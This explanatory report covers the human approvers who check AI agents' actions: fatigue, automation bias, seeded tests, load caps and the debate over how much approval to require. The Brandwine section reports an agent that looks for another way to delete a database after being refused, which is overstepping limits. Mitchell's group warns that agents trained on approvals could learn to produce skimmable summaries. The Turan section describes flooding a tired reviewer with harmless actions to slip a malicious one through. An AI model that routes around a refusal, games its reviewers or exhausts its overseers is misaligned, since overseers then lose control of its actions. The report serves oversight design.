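Researchers disagree about how much the rarity of targets affects experts. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe suggests that rarity may explain about half of the cancers that breast screening misses, and that people can't overcome it by trying harder. But Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. They point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, while people in their experiment usually answered in under 3 seconds. An approver who takes 75 seconds to read a request resembles the radiologists, but one who clicks through requests in two seconds each is more like the people in the experiment.

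Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people usually make fewer correct detections and also fewer false alarms. They need more convincing before they report a target, and they stop searching sooner. An approver who wrongly refuses few requests is therefore not necessarily a good one. Mixing in test requests that deserve denial would make such requests less rare, a remedy the next section discusses.

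### Accepting a machine's suggestion

Automation bias can affect a reviewer who is rested, has plenty of time and sees errors often. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. In an approval queue, accepting an agent's harmful proposal is an error of commission, and overlooking a problem because a classifier didn't flag it is an error of omission.

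*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on medical AI, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
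|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone, so part of the gap could come from right suggestions improving their ratings. The review is also narrative rather than systematic, so it doesn't combine all available studies into one estimate.

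*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compares participants' accuracy in interpreting X-ray images before and after they saw an AI system's answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

With these figures, the AI would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students. But average accuracy is the wrong way to judge the harm from automation bias in approvals, because it counts all errors equally and the approver is there to catch the rare cases in which the agent is wrong.

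Experience seems to make reviewers less likely to follow wrong advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infection diagnoses, medical students were the most likely to follow it. The study's measure of automation bias fell steadily with experience, and doctors with at least 11 years of practice showed none. The mammogram results are less reassuring, so experience probably protects only partially, to a degree that depends on the task.

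Agent requests may produce this bias more easily than diagnoses do. A radiologist can form an opinion from an image before seeing the AI's answer, but an approver usually has no opinion before the agent proposes an action, because the proposal starts the review. The software could at least show the user's instruction and the recorded facts first, and hide the agent's explanation until the approver has read them. None of these medical studies tested that arrangement.

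### Cigna's doctors and 1.2 seconds per claim

Hurried reviewers at the patent office approved applications, but the American health insurer Cigna had a system that made it quick to reject claims. Insurance laws and regulations require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 without opening the patients' files. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total.

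According to Consumer Action's (2023) summary of the report, an algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna considered acceptable for it and flagged mismatches. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, and one doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, published by Becker's Payer Issues, quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "We literally click and submit."

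Cigna disputes this, saying the system checks the billing codes for standard, low-cost procedures and helps it pay doctors faster, according to The Hospitalist. When two members sued over the denials, the company called the lawsuit "highly questionable". The algorithm may have been right about many of the claims, and the reported figures don't show how many denials were wrong. Decision time is usually weak evidence of rubber-stamping, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical record, so doctors could not have reviewed the files individually.

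Cigna had built a system in which the doctors could sign without reading, and former employees said the company knew that many patients would pay a bill of a few hundred dollars instead of appealing. The doctors weren't necessarily tired, habituated or too trusting, and warning them about automation bias would have changed little.

Time limits also applied to Cigna reviews outside this system. Dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica story. A former employee recalled doctors objecting that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

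Patent examiners and Cigna's doctors both lacked time to examine cases, but they made opposite decisions because their procedures made different answers easy. A patent examiner needs almost no written justification to grant a patent but has to do a search and write an argument to refuse one. At Cigna, a doctor could deny fifty claims with a few clicks. People who don't have time to judge a case tend to give whichever answer is easiest, and institutions have a reason to design procedures that make their preferred answer easy.

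In agent approval queues, that answer is usually "approve", because approval lets the task continue, while a denial may require an explanation and leave a user waiting. If a company blamed approvers for every accident but never for a delay, hurried approvers might start refusing good requests instead. A company should therefore look for both wrong approvals and wrong denials.

### How far these findings apply to agents' requests

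The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to approval queues than their size. Patent examiners lost hours of review time, whereas an approver might lose 15 seconds. Those seconds could matter more if the approver needs them to read the file name, or less if most requests are easy to judge.

A patent examiner works in one technical field, and a radiologist has years of training in reading images. By contrast, the approver in the example may have to judge a database command, a refund and an email to a supplier within five minutes. If specialists accept wrong suggestions and grant weak patents when hurried, a hurried generalist probably makes similar mistakes. But many agent requests are much simpler than a patent application, and software can supply facts that a patent examiner has to search for.

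The stakes also vary across these studies and across approval requests. Nobody was harmed when a participant missed a hammer, and people might take more care when the consequences are real. Errors still occurred in the surgery unit, where the stakes were high, but its results reflect the work of a whole team, not one person's decisions. The stakes can also be less visible to an approver than to a surgeon, because a customer whose data leaks isn't in the building, as a surgical patient is.

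Most people who approve AI agents' actions get little feedback on their mistakes. By contrast, the Patent Office reviews a sample of examiners' work for errors, and a wrongly denied insurance claim can come back as an appeal. Someone who approves hundreds of agent requests without hearing of a problem may reasonably conclude that skimming is safe, even if several of those approvals were wrong.

Whether reviewers can see the queue may matter too. The hospital used a tracking system to evaluate the staff who moved patients, which gave them a reason to hurry when requests piled up. Patent examiners have production quotas that the office checks every two weeks. A programmer who answers one prompt at a time has no visible backlog, though wanting to finish the task can create similar pressure. In a shared queue, a counter that shows "38 waiting" might encourage approvers to skim.

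Researchers don't appear to have randomly varied the length of a review queue and measured how many bad cases reviewers catch. The closest experiments, which Kc and Terwiesch describe, used simulated production lines. Workers adjusted their speed to the amount of unfinished work they could see between their own station and the next. But the experiments didn't measure the quality of the work, and the workers didn't have to approve or refuse anything.

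A company could run the missing experiment itself. It could give two groups of approvers the same requests and the same amount of time, tell one group that 3 requests were waiting and the other that 30 were, and compare the share of bad requests each group caught. If the group with the longer queue caught fewer, hiding the queue counter would be an easy improvement. If both groups did equally well, the company could leave the counter visible and look for other reasons that approvers miss bad requests.

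## Limiting approvers' load and testing their attention

A company that doesn't fully trust its rules can send more actions to a person. This makes the system safer only if the person can read the extra requests without becoming less careful about the others. Turan models what happens when the extra requests make the person less careful.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan labelled 125 possible actions by a coding agent: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Many were chosen because they are hard to judge. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically and the rest went to a simulated reviewer, so a lower threshold meant more approval requests.

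The reviewer's reliability depends on how many requests have already come in:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *ℓ* counts the requests so far, and *r*(*ℓ*) is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at that point. *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before their attention starts to decline. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. At the 45th request, the chance of catching one is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6, and from the 65th on it stays at 0.2.

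Dangerous actions can therefore get through in two ways. With a high threshold, many run without review. With a low one, they reach a reviewer who has stopped paying attention. Turan counted both kinds of miss at different thresholds, treating all 83 actions not labelled safe as dangerous:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer gets everything |
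|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When Turan ignored fatigue, the best policy was to send almost every action to the reviewer, because letting a forbidden action run counted as 50 times worse than asking an unnecessary question. With fatigue included, the best share to send was lower. Requests beyond that share had the lowest risk scores, and they used up attention the reviewer needed for the dangerous ones.

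An attacker could exploit this by submitting many harmless actions before a malicious one. If the software sends the reviewer 88% of the harmless actions, the malicious action has a 40% chance of approval after 50 harmless ones. If it sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 before the reviewer's attention starts to decline. The more selective filter only delays the attack, because after about 250 harmless actions the malicious one has an 80% chance of approval under either policy.

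Turan simulated the reviewers and assumed their fatigue rather than measuring it, choosing the capacities, the rate of decline and the 20% floor. Turan acknowledges that the best share is below 100% largely because of those choices. The shares of 64% and 72% also can't guide an ordinary company, because they come from a set of unusually difficult actions. The company with 40 agents sends its approver only 5% of actions.

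The simulated reviewer never recovers either. If the example company's approver had a capacity of 25 and received 40 requests an hour, they would reach the 20% floor in a little over an hour and a half and stay there for the rest of the shift. Real people take breaks, and their attention to security warnings partly recovers overnight.

In another respect, Turan's model overestimates reviewers. Its fresh reviewer catches every bad action, but Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, when they did best. That is a lower rate than the model gives an exhausted reviewer. Participants in Yan's and Hossain's studies did much better, but a large share of the actions they saw were bad.

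If we multiply Turan's whole curve by 0.17 to match the testers, the best share of actions to send to reviewers stays the same, because the benefit of asking and the damage from fatigue shrink by the same factor. But with a capacity of 50, the best policy then catches only about 13% of dangerous actions instead of 78%. When fresh reviewers miss this much, a company has more to gain from helping them recognise bad requests than from adjusting how many they get.

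### When one more request helps

The idea behind the model doesn't depend on Turan's numbers. Suppose the software can either run an action or ask the approver first. Asking prevents harm if the action is harmful and the approver notices, but it also leaves a little less attention for every request behind it. If all harmful actions are equally severe, asking helps only when:

*p* × *c* > *n* × *d*

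The left side is the expected gain, which is the chance *p* that this action is harmful times the approver's catch rate *c*. The right side is the expected loss, which is the number *n* of harmful requests still to come times the drop *d* in the chance of catching each one.

For example, suppose the approver catches half of all bad requests and has 200 requests left in the shift, 10 of which (5%) should be denied. Suppose each added request lowers the catch rate for the rest by a tenth of a percentage point. If an extra action has a 1% chance of being harmful, asking about it gains 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 expected catches and loses 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, so the company would be better off letting the action run. Asking becomes worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds 2%.

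If only 20 requests are left and one of them is bad, the threshold falls to 0.2%. An extra question does less damage late in a shift because fewer requests depend on the approver's remaining attention.

Severity can reverse the result. If the extra action is a database restore that would cost $20,000 if wrong, and the ten bad requests behind it are refunds of $500 each, asking about the restore saves $100 on average and loses $5. A rare but severe action is therefore worth asking about even when a minor one with the same chance of harm is not.

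Nobody has measured *d* well. Among Anthropic's testers, refusals fell by about 12 percentage points over roughly 50 prompts, or 0.24 points per prompt, though repetition may not have caused the whole fall. At that rate, the extra request in the example would need a 4.8% chance of being harmful, about the average for this queue. Turan assumes a decline of 2 points per request, more than eight times as steep. The company would have to measure its own *d* by testing its approvers at different points in a shift.

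### Caps on each approver's load

Research by Cummings and colleagues on people supervising several uncrewed vehicles at once suggests that operators perform worse when they are busy more than about 70% of the time. The example company's approver handles 40 requests an hour at 75 seconds each, and so is busy 83% of the time. A 70% limit would allow 33 requests an hour. Directing vehicles is a different job from judging refunds, so 70% is only a starting point until the company has its own results.

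*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study prepared for Australia's industry department, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, risk level and period of time. When requests exceed that limit, the system has to slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or bring in more reviewers.

If each of the company's 40 agents sends one request an hour, a cap of 33 requests an hour means pausing the seven agents whose work matters least. The cap ensures that the approver has some free time, which a limit on the number of waiting requests would not. With at most eight requests in the queue, an approver could still face 48 an hour all day, one after another.

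Pausing agents delays their work, so a manager may prefer to meet the cap by writing broader allow rules. In the example, this would mean sending people about 4.1% of all tool calls instead of 5%. Under the condition above, this is reasonable if the calls that no longer reach the approver are the ones least likely to do harm, weighted by severity. If the company instead allows whichever calls produce the most requests, it might stop asking about refunds just as someone starts to abuse them.

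The other way to stay below the cap is to hire more approvers. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running a bank's customer-service AI agent, while the language model's usage fees made up 20% to 25%. The proportions will differ elsewhere, but they explain why a company may be reluctant to hire a second approver and may ask the first to work faster instead.

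No one appears to have tested whether capping approvers' load helps them catch a larger share of bad agent requests. The patent examiners' results make this plausible, since the same examiners granted fewer doubtful patents when they had more time. But a cap can't help an approver who has enough time and still doesn't understand what a command does.

### Seeded tests

A company can measure the catch rate with seeded tests, which are harmless requests that look as if they should be denied, mixed in with real ones. If the approver approves one, the software records the miss and doesn't run the action. Anthropic's experiment used this method once per tester, but a company could use it continuously.

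Airports have long tested security screeners with a similar method, called threat image projection. Software adds the image of a knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. This gives screeners practice and feedback they would otherwise get little of, because real bombs are rare.

Reid and colleagues suggest testing approvers with invented failures, known bad outputs and replays of past near misses. The right answer to a past case may be unclear, so they propose that reviewers first judge it with plenty of time and resources. The company then shows the same kind of case to approvers under their normal load. The difference between the two results indicates how many problems people could recognise but miss under that load. If reviewers miss a case even with plenty of time, a lighter load won't help, and they probably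 need better information or training.

Reviewers often disagree about whether an action is safe. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Simulated reviewers may disagree more or less than real ones, but a test on which sensible people disagree would measure the approver's attitude to risk as well as their attention. A refund to an account that doesn't belong to the customer is therefore a better test than a slightly unusual software update.

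The tests should also include requests that look suspicious but deserve approval. Otherwise, an approver could get a perfect score by denying every unusual request, and the company would learn nothing about wrong denials.

### How many tests a company needs

A few tests say little about one person. To estimate a catch rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with the usual 95% confidence, a company needs about this many:

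1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

For a catch rate of 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 tests. A margin of 5 points would take about 384 tests. If an approver catches five out of ten tests, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

The example company's approver receives 320 requests in an eight-hour shift. At three tests a shift, 96 tests take 32 shifts, or more than six working weeks. The tests add less than four minutes of reviewing a day. The main difficulty is that the approver's habits may change during those weeks, in which case the result is an average of good and bad periods.

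A team of eight approvers would produce 96 test results in four shifts. That is enough to judge whether the queue as a whole works, but not to compare individuals. The team's overall catch rate may also hide differences between kinds of request. For example, a 50% rate could mean that approvers catch nearly every bad refund but hardly any bad database commands. Measuring both rates to within 10 percentage points could take almost 200 tests in total.

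Tests also change the behavior they measure. In a queue where only one real request in a thousand is bad, three tests a shift would outnumber real bad requests by about nine to one. The tests may help approvers catch bad requests, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. But the measured catch rate applies only while the tests continue. If a company stops testing after a good month, it knows only how its approvers behave when they expect tests.

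*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting known errors and giving approvers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. It also warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people are judged by it. Approvers who fear for their jobs may learn to recognise the tests or warn each other about them. They would have less reason to cheat if managers told them that tests exist and used the results to change workloads instead of punishing people.

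### Reading time

The easiest sign of inattention to measure is how long a request stays open, because software records it automatically. An approver who accepts a database restore after two seconds hasn't read the details, though a request can also stay open for a long time without being read.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for warning signs, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or complicated requests taking no longer to review than simple ones. If an approver spends six seconds both on a request to rename a folder and on one to restore a database, something is probably wrong, even if the average review time looks normal. They also propose tracking whether approvers ask for more information as the stakes rise, but say this idea is new and still needs testing.

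These patterns can also have innocent explanations. An approver may get faster with experience, or may read the restore request quickly because they already know about the outage. Short reviews are best used to choose which approvals a colleague should re-examine. Setting a minimum reading time is less promising, because penalties for fast answers helped little in the search experiments.

### Second approvers

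If two approvers each catch half of all bad requests and their misses are independent, together they catch 75%. If the second mostly trusts the first and catches only one in ten of the bad requests the first missed, together they catch 55%. How much a second approver helps therefore depends on how independently the two judge, as Citibank's mistaken payment showed.

In Hossain's study, reviewers with a conventional prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. Two such reviewers working independently would both approve about 30%, and would spend about 33 seconds in total. One reviewer with the ledger, which explained how earlier steps related to the request, approved 24% in about the same time. Wrong denials would also be similar, at about 16% for the pair and 14% for the single reviewer. The study was small, but it suggests that a company should improve its approval requests before paying for a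 second reviewer.

A second approver is more useful when they know something the first doesn't. Amazon took this approach in March 2026 after a series of failures on its shopping site. Four serious incidents occurred in one week (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*), and one outage lasted nearly six hours. The new rule requires junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for any change made with AI assistance, according to Futurism's *Amazon Admits Extensive AI Use Is Wreaking Havoc on Its Core Business*, which cites the Financial Times.

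Amazon disputes how much AI contributed. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the company said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that the AI had not written faulty code. An engineer had followed advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer might have known that the page was out of date, but a second junior engineer might well have consulted it too.

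Amazon doesn't appear to have published evidence on whether the rule reduced outages. The rule shifts review work to a smaller group, the senior engineers. If each of them signs off for five colleagues who produce more code with AI every month, the second review can become as hurried as the first. Amazon was cutting staff at the time, and Futurism reported a target of 30,000 corporate jobs.

It seems best to require a second approval only for severe actions. If all 40 requests an hour needed two approvals, the company would need two approvers, each busy 83% of the time. If they split the queue instead, each would be busy 42% of the time, which would leave enough time for both to read the severe requests.

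### Breaks and rotation

Rotation replaces a tired approver or moves that person to different work for a while. In Turan's model, if bad requests are spread evenly among 100 requests, one reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch about 56% of them, while two reviewers who took 50 requests each would catch about 87%. The improvement follows from the assumption that each new reviewer starts fresh, so it shows how rotation might help but is not evidence that it does.

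Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and rotation, including rotation between doing a task with AI and without it. They draw on older research about monitoring automated systems, not on trials with people who approve agents' actions. Rotation should help with tiredness and perhaps with habituation. But moving an approver from one stream of identical approval cards to another might bring little relief, and a break won't supply knowledge the approver never had or has forgotten.

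Doing some of the work by hand could help approvers remember how it is done. Reid and colleagues suggest setting aside a proportion of decisions for people to make themselves. At the example company, an approver might handle ten refund cases a week from start to finish, using the customer's messages to decide what each refund should be. The approver would then be more likely to notice when an agent proposes the wrong amount.

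When approvers rotate in a shared queue, the next approver doesn't know what has happened so far. If the database failed at 13:50 and the shift changed at 14:00, the incoming approver might see a restart request without knowing that two earlier restarts failed. A short handover or a request that lists the earlier steps reduces this problem.

### Reasons before approval

Software can also prompt the approver to think before it shows the agent's recommendation or accepts an answer. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that these functions reduced people's overreliance on an AI system significantly more than simple explanations of its advice did.

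However, people liked these designs less. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, so an approver who dislikes that kind of work may benefit least from a feature meant to make them pay attention. The participants were making decisions with an AI system's advice, and the size of the effect could be quite different for approvers who clear a queue of agent requests for months.

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to apply the idea to agents. The approver could record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" For the database restore, a useful answer would be "that no orders have come in since 02:00". Writing this down would give the approver a reason to check it, and anyone who reviewed the decision later could see which assumption was wrong.

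The company can't ask for a written reason on every request. If writing one takes 20 seconds, the average review rises from 75 to 95 seconds, and 40 requests would take more than 63 minutes of work every hour. The queue would grow without limit, and approvers would soon paste "looks fine" into the box. If only the two high-priority requests each hour need a reason, the hourly workload rises by 40 seconds.

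Approving a request usually takes less effort than denying it. Asking approvers to write a sentence justifying their decision when they approve a severe action would reduce that difference.

### More effort or fewer approvals

Mitchell and Ghosh, of the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi, of the research institute Data & Society, want companies to make approvals demand more thought. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, instead wants companies to ask for fewer approvals.

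Mitchell and colleagues argue that somebody has to judge an agent's actions while it works. An agent is useful because it can deal with situations that nobody planned for, so its developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance. Checking only the final result misses mistakes and comes too late for irreversible ones.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current products make people worse at judging an agent's actions. An approver who rarely does the underlying task loses the knowledge needed to judge it, and one who mostly clicks "approve" gets out of the habit of questioning. Developers may make this worse if they treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or adjust an agent. Tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the agent could learn to produce more of them, which would make careless approval even easier. Mitchell and colleagues predict this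 loop but don't show that it has happened in a deployed product.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, they argue, while an agent acts, so the user has to follow a plan with many steps as it runs. They also argue that better explanations won't be enough, because people rarely read them closely and they can be wrong. Explanations also don't give a tired approver a rest or remove a production target. Their evidence of declining skills is more mixed. It includes people's own accounts and an early study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measures how well someone catches a bad agent request.

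Brandwine doubts that people can stay attentive when they keep getting the same question. In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), an interview for the technology news site The Register, he predicts that people who approve agents' actions repeatedly will do a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He compares them with new hospital staff, who respond to every alarm until they have heard enough false ones to stop. If people relax when a patient's life is at stake, a company shouldn't expect them to be more disciplined about a software command. He would use human approval "judiciously, where you absolutely need it".

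His alternative relies on permissions and responsibility. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* describes three layers of permissions at Amazon: fixed rules against destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions that the software generates for each task. Every agent also has its own identity, so the log shows that an agent acted on Eric's behalf, rather than that Eric acted. Whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for any outage it causes, even if nobody approved the individual step.

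Brandwine admits that denying permission doesn't always stop an agent. An agent told to upgrade a database may fixate on deleting and recreating it, and look for another way to do so if the software refuses. He reports that explaining to the agent that the deletion would disrupt the live service works far better, though he gives no figures. Holding people responsible afterward may make them more careful when they set up an agent, but it doesn't help them predict what the agent will do, and it can't restore a deleted database.

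*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, published by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in April 2026, recommends human approval before an agent changes valuable live data, starts a financial transaction or sends out sensitive information. It does so even though Amazon sells services for running agents and benefits if customers can run more of them with fewer staff. It advises against requiring approval for routine, low-risk actions, because too many requests make approval reflexive and shift the blame to people who were "placed in a position to fail".

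Mitchell and colleagues also want to save approvers' attention for decisions that need human judgment, and recommend limits on what an agent may do alone. The two sides disagree about whether careful design can keep people attentive to the approvals that remain. No published study has followed approvers for months with and without such design measures, so it isn't yet known which side is right.

AWS's and Mitchell's approaches each help address a weakness in the other. AWS recommends recording what the agent proposed, what the person decided and what happened, then giving the agent more freedom for the kinds of operation where the record is good. But if the person approved everything without reading it, their agreement with the agent isn't evidence that its proposals were sound, and some harm never shows up in the outcomes. The company needs seeded tests to know whether the approvals in its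 record reflect actual review. Mitchell's questions and written reasons take so much time that they are practical only if permissions have already removed most of the requests.

The example company should therefore begin with Brandwine's advice and forbid actions no agent should ever take, such as issuing a $10 million refund. It can't use a permission to decide on the database restore in advance, because restoring is sometimes the right action and sometimes a disaster. The extra effort that Mitchell and colleagues recommend is worthwhile for the few requests like this.

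### What the law asks of a human check

Some approval gates exist because a law or regulator requires human involvement. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or reverse it. The article doesn't set a minimum catch rate or a maximum number of cases per person.

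These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. An agent that cancels shop orders probably isn't high-risk, so for many approval queues the Act is a guide to good practice, not an obligation.

European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person, such as refusing a loan. A company can't avoid these restrictions by adding a person who signs whatever the software proposes. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer who approves fifty refusals with one click would struggle to meet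 that standard.

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, asks for controls in proportion to the risk. The Business Times reports that the regulator's guidelines link controls to a firm's exposure and to the scale and nature of its AI use. A separate framework for agents in finance covers how firms should authorise and record agents' actions and when to escalate them to a person. With proportionate controls, a bank might require a person to approve a large transfer to a new recipient but let an agent assemble documents without approval.

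Rules of this kind are hard to comply with. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents may be too fast and too numerous for people to monitor in real time, and that some of their actions may be impossible to undo. Even effective oversight can cost so much that an agent is no longer worth using. A company that has to show its reviewers are competent could present its seeded test results instead of an approval log.
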